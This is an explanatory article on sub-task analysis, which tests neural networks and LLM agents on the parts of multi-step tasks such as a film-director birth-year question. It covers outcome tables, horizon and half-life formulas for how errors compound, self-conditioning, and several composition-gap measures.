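# Sub-task analysis: testing a neural network on the parts of a task to find where it fails

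## What sub-task analysis is

Sub-task analysis tests a learned system on the smaller tasks that a whole task seems to require, so that the tester can trace a failure on the whole task to one of its parts. The tester defines these sub-tasks. The method is simplest when engineers have built a system from separate programs and can inspect what passes between them. Researchers also apply it to large language models and the agents that run on them, where they can observe much less. The practice has no single founding paper and goes by several names.

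Most of the systems concerned are neural networks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections. A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to do language tasks such as translating or summarising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that plans and acts towards a goal over many steps, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods.

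Benchmarks with many-step tasks typically report an end-to-end score, which is how often a system gets the whole task right. This score shows how often a system fails but not where. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to put several camera views in time order and gets the order wrong. The model may be unable to reason about time, or it may reason about time well enough but misjudge where the camera stood, which the ordering depends on. The wrong answer and its score would be the same in either case. Similarly, *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, points out that automatic checkers report whether a run succeeded but not why it failed.

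### A film question and its two sub-tasks

The question "In which year was the director of this film born?" has two obvious sub-tasks: naming the director and giving the director's birth year.

Researchers often use questions of this kind. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark of 192,606 questions, of which 86,979 are classed as compositional. Each compositional question combines two recorded facts that share a middle term. For the film question, the facts are (film, director, person) and (person, date of birth, date), and the person is the middle term. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) reproduces one item from the benchmark, which asks for the date of birth of the director of *Best Friends* (1982). The director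 is Norman Jewison.

A more obscure film makes a better test case because a model is less likely to have memorized the answer. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) prints the passages that a model receives with a question about *Rough Going*, a 1925 silent western. One passage names Wally Van as the director, and another gives his dates as 1880–1974. The model therefore has to take the name from the first passage and look for it in the second. Ho and colleagues require that the film's article mention the director but not contain the final answer. This rule prevents a model that relies on the supplied articles rather than memory from skipping the director step by reading the answer in the film's article.

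*π-CoT* (2025) has a model translate questions into a logic-programming language, which gives a compact way to write this structure. The film question becomes `director("Rough Going", A1), date_of_birth(A1, A2)`. A1 stands for the director and appears in both parts. The whole question is more than two separate questions only because the model has to carry A1 from one part to the other.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 such film questions correctly. The first names the wrong director in all 40 failures but makes no mistakes on birth years. The second names every director correctly but gets 40 birth years wrong. Their end-to-end scores are identical, but training on more film credits might help the first model and would not help the second. Finding such differences is a major reason to test sub-tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes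 a procedure that locates a failure in a particular operation and then finds or builds training data to match.

The direct way to tell the two models apart is an isolated test, which poses one sub-task by itself. The tester asks "Who directed *Rough Going*?" and, separately, "In which year was Wally Van born?" The second question already contains the director's name, so a model can answer it correctly without knowing who directed the film.

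### Four possible results

The tester can use the answers to the parts and to the whole to sort every item into one of four groups. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) sets out these groups for questions about pictures. A main question might be "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", with "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" as a sub-question. The paper applies the scheme to Pythia, a leading picture-question model of 2018. The table shows the paper's figures, which count pairs of one main question and one sub-question, beside invented answers to the film question. Franklyn Farnum, who appears in the table, was the star of *Rough Going*.

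| Sub-tasks | Whole | Invented answers for *Rough Going* | Pythia's share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Director Van; Van born 1880; final answer 1880 | 50.05% |
| Right | Wrong | Director Van; Van born 1880; final answer 1925 | 17.40% |
| A part wrong | Right | Director Farnum; Van born 1880; final answer 1880 | 19.73% |
| A part wrong | Wrong | Director Farnum; Van born 1880; final answer is Farnum's birth year | 12.83% |

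When a model gets both the main task and its sub-tasks right, the result is consistent with the model working through the steps, and it should raise the tester's confidence somewhat. It does not prove that the model used the sub-task answers to reach the main one. Selvaraju and colleagues decline to claim that a model calls the bananas ripe *because* it has seen that they are yellow.

When a model gets the parts right but the whole wrong, this suggests that it fails at joining the steps. In the invented case, the model can produce "Van" and "1880" separately, but it returns the year of the film instead of combining them. (The composition gap, a measure of how often this happens, belongs with isolated tests.) Two other explanations need to be ruled out. One is that the tester left out a step. Selvaraju and colleagues checked for this by giving people the sub-questions and their answers but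 no picture. At least two out of three people could then answer 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% without the sub-questions and answers. So the sub-questions were usually enough, but for roughly one main question in ten they may not have been, and a wrong answer there need not be a failure of reasoning. The other explanation is presentation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* notes that a model can have the knowledge and do the main reasoning correctly, then lose the point through formatting, wordiness or wrong units. For example, a checker that accepts only four digits will reject a full sentence containing the right year.

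When a model gets the whole task right but a sub-task wrong, an end-to-end score completely hides the failure, because it counts the result as a success. Such a result suggests luck or a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the right final answer that skips the sub-tasks the tester had in mind. In an example from *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020), the model correctly answers "1999" but fails when asked for the intermediate fact. It may have found the year by matching the words "Guns N Roses" in the surrounding text. A model faced with the film question might likewise pick out the birth year of whichever person in the passages looks like a film director.

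Pythia got the sub-question wrong in 28.27% of the pairs where it got the main question right. Some of these cases have causes other than shortcuts. Many of the picture questions are yes-or-no questions, so a blind guess is often right, whereas a guessed birth year almost never is. A model might also judge the bananas by their black spots, which no sub-question covered, or misunderstand the wording of the sub-question.

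The tester learns least when the sub-answer and the final answer are both wrong. The wrong sub-answer could explain the wrong final answer, but the model might also have failed at the later steps. The final answer sometimes helps show which step failed. If the model wrongly names Farnum as the director and then gives Farnum's birth year, the birth-year step seems to have worked correctly on the wrong name, so the error is in the director step. If the model gives a random year, the tester can't tell whether the birth-year step also failed. The tester can then supply the right name and ask again, which is the principle of a substitution experiment.

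### The tester's steps and the system's own

What these inferences can establish depends on the kind of system being tested. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a practical guide for engineers, describes a program that decides whether a photograph shows a Siamese cat. The program has two components, which are separately built parts whose input and output an engineer can read and replace. A detector finds the cat and crops the picture around it, and a classifier decides the breed from the crop. When the program misses a Siamese cat, the engineer looks at the crop. If it shows a pile of rocks, the classifier was right to reject it and the detector is at fault. Ng imagines checking 100 mistakes this way and finding that 90 come from the detector, in which case the engineer should spend the next months improving the detector.

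In a system like this, the sub-tasks are steps the system actually performs. It produces the crop, and the classifier receives nothing else. Even so, the whole system can perform badly when each component performs well. Ng's example is a self-driving car with one component that detects cars, one that detects pedestrians and one that plans a path. Each component performs as well as a human given the same input, but the car drives much worse than a person. Ng argues that the design must be flawed, because the path planner needs information that no component supplies, such as the position of the lane markings.

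A single trained network takes in the film question and outputs a year, and nobody has labelled the many numbers it computes in between, so the tester has no intermediate result, such as a crop, to inspect. "Name the director" is the step the tester expects. The network may do something like it, or it may get from the film to a year by some association that has no ordinary name. An isolated test shows that the network can name Van when asked, but not that it does so when it answers 1880 to the full question. Hu and colleagues note that neither isolated sub-questions nor the reasoning a model writes out before its answer necessarily reflects what the model relies on in the full task. Finding out whether a network's internal structure follows the tester's steps requires other methods, which examine the network directly.

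Agents fall somewhere between these cases. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail, divides the request "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option" into four sub-tasks: retrieve the user's profile, get the reservations, find the cheapest alternative, and modify the reservation. Retrieving the profile requires a call to the airline's software, which a log can capture, but choosing the cheapest flight from a list may happen entirely inside the model. *MobileWeave* (2026), on phone-operating agents, has the same problem with tasks in which the agent looks something up and then acts on what it found. Its checker tests only the final action, so the lookup has no result of its own. To determine which step failed, the analysis has to rely on which pages the agent opened and what text it typed.

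### Near relatives and other names

Sub-task analysis is easy to confuse with two older kinds of diagnosis, which Raji and colleagues describe in an appendix on alternatives to benchmark scores.

One method sorts a system's errors by type of input. A tester may find that a translation program often fails on sentences with negation, or that a face-analysis program makes most of its errors on darker-skinned women, a disparity hidden by the overall average. The method is old. Raji and colleagues trace the table of confused categories to a 1955 study of how people hear speech sounds, and related work on medical diagnosis to 1947. The method groups whole items without dividing them into parts. Applied to the film questions, it might show that a model does badly on silent films, but not whether the model fails to find the directors or their birth years.

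The other is ablation, which Newell named in 1975 by analogy with biology. The tester removes parts of a system one by one and measures how much performance drops. According to Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, ablation explains how a system came to beat a much poorer baseline, while analysis of errors by component explains why it still falls short of perfection. In the slides' spam-filter example, accuracy is 99.9% with every feature in place. Removing the email text parser features, after other features are already gone, lowers accuracy from 98.9% to 95%, so the parser features account for most of the gain over the 94% baseline. The exercise doesn't identify the cause of the remaining 0.1% error.

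Terminology varies between sources. Ng's book calls the procedure for component systems "error analysis by parts", and the slides shorten this to "error analysis". Raji and colleagues use "error analysis" to mean sorting errors by input. The course lecture *Ceiling Analysis* uses that name for a way to learn which component is worth engineers' time before they spend weeks on one that hardly matters. Researchers working on question answering use the term "sub-question evaluation". For long agent tasks, the usual approach is milestone scoring, which gives credit for intermediate results that a tester can check. Failure attribution means identifying the step in a recorded run whose error caused the final failure, but *Aegis* applies the term to earlier studies that gave each failed task a single label, and finds such labels too coarse to show what needs fixing.

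There are several kinds of evidence about where a system fails. Researchers can calculate how success on single steps relates to success on the whole task. They can test the steps directly, using isolated tests and substitution experiments, or use milestone counts and failure attribution to analyze what the system did during a run. They can also examine a network's internals to look for the steps inside it.

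## How success on single steps adds up to success on the whole task

A tester who knows how often a model gets each step right can use simple arithmetic to predict how often it will complete the whole task, then compare that prediction with the end-to-end score. The prediction depends on assumptions about how the steps relate to one another, and experiments on language models contradict several of these assumptions.

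### The product rule and the horizon formula

If a task has t steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each step with the same probability p, independently of the others, then its chance of completing the task is pᵗ. Under these assumptions, a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this rule around to ask how long a task a model can manage. They define the horizon length H as the number of steps at which the success rate drops below a chosen threshold s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

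H = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounding up to a whole step. For a threshold of 50% and p = 0.99, this is 0.6931 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success on one step | Steps until whole-task success drops below 80% | Steps until it drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 99% | 23 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 224 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,232 | 6,932 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the horizon about ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress seems to slow when scores on short tasks level off, even though the length of task a model can complete can keep growing.

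The same sensitivity makes prediction difficult. A model with p = 0.99 will get a perfect score on a 100-item test more than a third of the time, and a model with p = 0.999 usually will. The test would barely separate the two models, even though their horizons differ by a factor of ten.

Steps usually differ in difficulty, so the tester multiplies their separate success rates. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose this product as a baseline for judging long tasks. In their example, a coding agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time. The product is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so compounding alone would explain a 41% success rate on all four repairs. A 10% success rate would need some further explanation. They define the "horizon residual" as the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success, which here is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41.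 A positive residual could come from a cluttered conversation history, damage done by earlier edits or a forgotten goal, and further experiments are needed to tell these causes apart.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can give the wrong success rate for the whole task when the averages cover unlike tasks. Suppose a model always passes both steps on half the tasks, and passes each step independently 60% of the time on the other half. It averages 80% on each step, and the product of those averages is 64%. Its expected success rate is actually 68%, the average of 100% and 36% (60% × 60%).

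### What average scores can prove

An item that is hard for one sub-task is often hard for another. If a film rarely appears in a model's training data, the model may be unable to name the director or give the director's dates, so its failures on the two sub-tasks will tend to occur on the same items.

Suppose a model passes each of two sub-tasks on 80 of 100 items. If its failures are independent, it should pass both on about 64. If it fails both on the same 20 items, it passes both on 80. If the failures are on 40 different items, it passes both on 60. The same averages are therefore consistent with joint success anywhere from 60% to 80%.

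Suppose a model passes each of two sub-tasks on 80 of 100 items. It would pass both on about 64 items if the results were independent, but the actual number could be anywhere from 60 to 80. Averages alone therefore prove that the model fails some items whose parts it can do only when its end-to-end score is below 60%. A score of 62% could mean that it passed both sub-tasks on only 62 items and combined the answers correctly each time. A score of 70% could mean that it passed both on 80 items and failed to combine the answers on ten of them. A score above 80% would prove that it gets some items right despite failing a part. At 60% or above, the tester needs item-by-item results to find out whether the model has trouble combining the steps. Those results also give the composition gap, which is the share of failures among items whose parts are all right.

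If a network succeeds on each of t sub-tasks at rate p, its lowest possible rate of success on all of them together is 1 − t(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. For the four repairs at 80%, this minimum is 20%, so an observed 10% would show a loss even without assuming independence. With five repairs the minimum is zero, so no end-to-end score could show a loss without that assumption.

Errors in real models seem to be correlated. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, and found that the product rule fitted poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes its text and cause a mistake only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, one for the rate of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong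 directions. It predicts near-perfect accuracy on short tasks, then a decline that follows a power of the length, which is eventually slower than the product rule's exponential decline. The formula matched most of their data, from about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely in one case. If the account is right, a tester who estimates p from short tasks will overestimate accuracy on tasks long enough for the decline to have begun.

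### Alternative routes and corrected errors

The product rule also assumes that every step must succeed, which is untrue if the model can take a shortcut or a second valid route. If a task has two independent routes and a model completes each 64% of the time, at least one will work 87% of the time.

Self-correction has a similar effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps, detects half of its errors, and retries the step once when it detects one. Its success rate per step rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 88%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 28%.

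Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built correction into every step. Their system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. A separate call to a model handles each move, and MAKER keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

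pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring the chosen answer at each step to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. These figures assume that repeated answers to the same step fail independently. Because some errors tend to occur together, MAKER also discards answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting.

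Each call receives only the information needed for its own move. *LEAD* (2026), which also uses the puzzle, describes a similar method that supplies only the current state, so earlier errors do not build up in the model's context. Both methods require someone to divide the task into suitable steps beforehand. For tasks with retries or several possible routes, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating whole runs from the measured behaviour at each step instead of multiplying success rates.

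### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether accuracy per step stays constant. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives it one or more of the words. The model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

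The words act as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do next or recall any facts. Its failures should therefore come from carrying out the steps, which the paper calls execution.

The paper measures both task accuracy and turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any error up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total at that turn, even if that total was already wrong. If every step had the same chance of success, independent of earlier steps, task accuracy would fall with each turn while turn accuracy stayed level.

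The main experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If step accuracy were constant, a horizon of 15 turns would correspond to about 95.5% per step, so Qwen3-32B's first-turn score would have suggested a much longer horizon. Turn accuracy instead fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

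The paper counts formatting errors as failures, along with arithmetic errors. About a tenth of the samples broke the required answer format, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often because it tried to write out the addition inside its answer.

In isolated tests reported in an appendix, models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. When they were given each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, but they still did much better than on the full task. The two obvious sub-tasks, lookup and addition, therefore explain little of the failure. Keeping track of the total is a third sub-task, and it seems to be harder when the model also has to look up numbers.

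### Planted errors and self-conditioning

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the conversation itself reduces accuracy. Larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in larger models, and more errors caused a larger drop. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning and suggests that models trained to predict a likely continuation tend to follow a history full of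 mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning makes errors on different steps dependent on each other, but it cannot reduce the number of error-free runs, because a model has no mistakes to condition on until it makes its first. When a task requires every step to be correct, task accuracy depends only on how the model performs after a correct history, so any decline in it must come from other causes, such as length. Self-conditioning matters when a run can still succeed after an error, because it makes recovery less likely.

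Agents can also inherit errors from their own earlier work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

Thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before answering, did not show self-conditioning in the running-sum test. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of likely continuations, or because the reasoning from earlier turns is dropped from the conversation, so the model treats each turn more independently. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.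 Hiding older turns helped, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Thinking also let models add more numbers in a single turn. Without it, no tested model could handle more than six words in one turn at 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These rankings are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four, but some of their successors still score lower on longer sequences in other tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing executable code for 3D worlds. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool. Scores grouped by length can't show whether individual steps became harder or ordinary errors compounded.

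### Steps that change in company

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked several components of a task through the same 400-step runs of Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model kept a ledger. For each record, it had to write a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before.

The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model became no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The late errors came from failing to recognise codes last seen 150 or 300 steps before, and from false alarms on new codes. The error rate can therefore rise because later steps are harder, even if the model gets no worse during the run.

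Serval also raised the counter by ten once, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. Turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, would count those later entries as correct because each is one more than the entry before, even though every one is wrong. An early mistake can therefore count once or at every later step, depending on the score used.

Even unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one alone, then put several into one prompt. Accuracy fell by more than the error rates on single questions predicted. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on difficult science questions fell by about seven percentage points when it received ten at once.

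The models also reasoned less about each question when the prompt contained more of them. In the median case, reasoning per question was roughly proportional to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions in the prompt, so each of ten questions would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. Performance fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, with no comparable drop on simple factual questions with one-word answers. Testing a step in isolation is therefore more likely to overstate performance if the step takes a lot of reasoning.

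### The half-life of an agent

Many practical tasks have no agreed list of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to time instead. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, including software engineering and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Researchers in survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, call this a constant hazard rate.

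Under a constant hazard, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the agent's half-life. The half-life equals the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

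The horizon formula still applies, with minutes in place of steps. The 80% time horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

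Sub-tasks offer a simple explanation for the model. If a longer task contains more of them, and failing any one ruins the attempt, success will decline exponentially with task length. The predicted success on a one-hour task is the same whether the tester treats it as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord did not include a formal statistical test and left open whether the pattern would hold for other tasks.

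Human results fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. The gap may arise because people are better at correcting mistakes. The human curve also combines people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

### Whether the hazard is constant

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ) and λ sets how long the agent tends to last. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The agents' k values were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37.

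The difference is largest where users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about three seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that estimates of 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

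It is also uncertain whether the hazard declines during any single task. If an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, its overall success rate is 72% on 10-minute tasks, 25% on 100-minute tasks and 12.5% on 200-minute tasks. The combined curve drops steeply and then flattens, as it would if the hazard were declining, even though the hazard is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

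Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. A Weibull value of 0.6 across a collection of tasks is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, so measuring the same curve more precisely can't show which of these happens.

Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, its runs on any one task will all have the same outcome. Zhao used this pattern to reanalyse METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. The second finding is fragile, because in the newer of METR's two data releases it disappeared when the analysis included only tasks whose human times came from timed attempts. It also holds only if the opening steps of a long task are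 as easy as they would be if they were the whole task.

Zhao tested that requirement with chains of calculations in which each step multiplies the current value by one given number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, and did the same with versions that added 24 more steps to the end. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop, about 32 percentage points, when the chains went from 48 to 96 steps.

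Follow-up tests suggested that longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause. For Qwen3-8B, the lists added only 144 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The evidence covers two models and one artificial task, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks, but it does show that a short test can overestimate the success rate on the same steps in a longer task. End-to-end scores usually can't reveal this, because they would look the same if the later steps were harder. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points, on tasks of different lengths that begin with comparable steps.

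## Testing each sub-task on its own

Testers give the model each whole question and also each of its sub-tasks separately. They then compare the results question by question, because average scores often can't show whether a model has trouble combining steps.

### Right answers with a failed part

In 2020, Tang, Ng and Tung applied this design to HotpotQA, a collection of questions that crowd-workers wrote from pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs. A program split each two-step question into two sub-questions and extracted the intermediate answer. Annotators then checked and corrected the output to produce 1,000 verified items. The "1999" example in the first section comes from one of these items. Its full question is in which year Guns N' Roses promoted a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question is which film this is (*End of Days*), and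 the second is in which year the band promoted *End of Days* (1999). The system reads the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight distracting ones.

The three systems tested, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, were among the best published at the time. The table gives DFGN's results, counting an answer as right only if it exactly matches the recorded answer.

| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Share of questions |
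|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5% |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly (the sum of the first four rows). This includes 35.1% (9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5) where it got at least one sub-question wrong, which is 60.4% of its correct answers (35.1 / 58.1). The corresponding share is 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

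In the most common of these cases, the system fails only the first sub-question. In the Guns N' Roses example, the system named *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film from one of the distracting paragraphs, but still gave 1999 as the final answer. Tang, Ng and Tung noticed that the wording of the second sub-question often closely resembled the text around the answer, so a system can take the word-matching shortcut without identifying the film.

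On 17.2% of the questions, DFGN got the whole question right but the second sub-question wrong. The shortcut doesn't explain these failures. The second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question and names the film outright, so it should be easier, and a system that finds answers by matching nearby words should have found the same answer again. The form of the question is a likelier cause. A system built for long two-step questions may handle short ones less well, or the split may have produced an awkward sentence that the annotators let through. A system can therefore fail a sub-question because of its wording rather than because it lacks the ability being tested.

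Strict scoring also added failures, because exact matching rejects "1986 to 2013" when the recorded answer is "from 1986 to 2013". When the experimenters accepted close partial matches, the share of right answers with a failed part fell to 48.9% for DFGN and to about 38% and 39% for the other two systems.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated the test on a modern language model, Gemma-3-27B, using the HotpotQA sub-questions and their translations. They first discarded every question that the tested models could answer without all the required documents, which removes the simplest shortcut. With everything in English, the model failed a sub-question in 12% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. This share was higher when the question and documents were in different languages. For questions in Chinese, the model failed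 only the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where its full answer was correct.

These failures don't prove that the model skipped the first step. Meng and colleagues removed words from the documents and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Even when the model had failed the first sub-question, the document needed for that step accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. In most of these cases, its share was larger than when the model had answered everything correctly. So the model was using the document in some way, even though it couldn't answer a direct question about it.

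### Right parts, wrong answer

DFGN also failed 4.9% of the questions after getting both sub-questions right. Failures of this kind make up the composition gap, which as a formula is:

composition gap = (parts all right, whole wrong) / (parts all right)

For DFGN this is 4.9 / (23.0 + 4.9), or 17.6%. On this evidence, the system gave right answers despite failing one or more parts much more often than it failed to combine parts it knew.

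*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced the measure and tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) extended the test to newer models and more tasks, and plotted the gap as a share of the items for which the model could solve every step.

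Other papers use the same or a similar name for different quantities. Meng and colleagues divide by all the questions the model answered wrongly. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the end-to-end score from the share of items with both parts right. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) takes the end-to-end score and subtracts the score that the product rule predicts, which is the product of the success rates on the parts. The four measures give very different numbers when applied to DFGN's results.

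| Measure | Used by | Result for DFGN |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with all parts right, as a share of items with all parts right | Khandelwal and Pavlick | 17.6% |
| Failures with all parts right, as a share of all failures | Meng and colleagues | 11.7% |
| Share of items with all parts right, minus end-to-end score | Alazraki and colleagues | −30.2 points |
| End-to-end score, minus product of success rates on the parts | Hosseini and colleagues | +31.2 points |

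The last two have opposite signs because the subtractions run in opposite directions. Both indicate that DFGN did better on whole questions than its results on the parts would suggest. On 4.9% of questions, DFGN got both parts right but failed to combine them. Subtraction hides these failures completely because they are outnumbered by the questions DFGN got right despite failing parts.

The product of the step accuracies can also hide failures to combine steps, because a model's successes on the two steps may tend to fall on the same questions. Alazraki and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step factual questions from Press and colleagues. The model got 63.2% of the first steps and 45.6% of the second steps right, which gives a product of 28.8%. It got both steps right on 42.4% of the questions but answered only 36.8% of the whole questions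 correctly, so it failed to combine steps it could do on at least 5.6% of the questions. Comparing the 36.8% with the product alone would suggest that the model combined the steps better than expected.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Khandelwal and Pavlick used 18 two-step tasks, including the film question from the first section, which they tested with 2,180 films. The prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a new input, such as a film title, and an ordinary model has to give the final answer immediately. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the composition gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, how often the model knew both steps was uncorrelated with how often it answered the whole question correctly.

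They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Models compared | Composition gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
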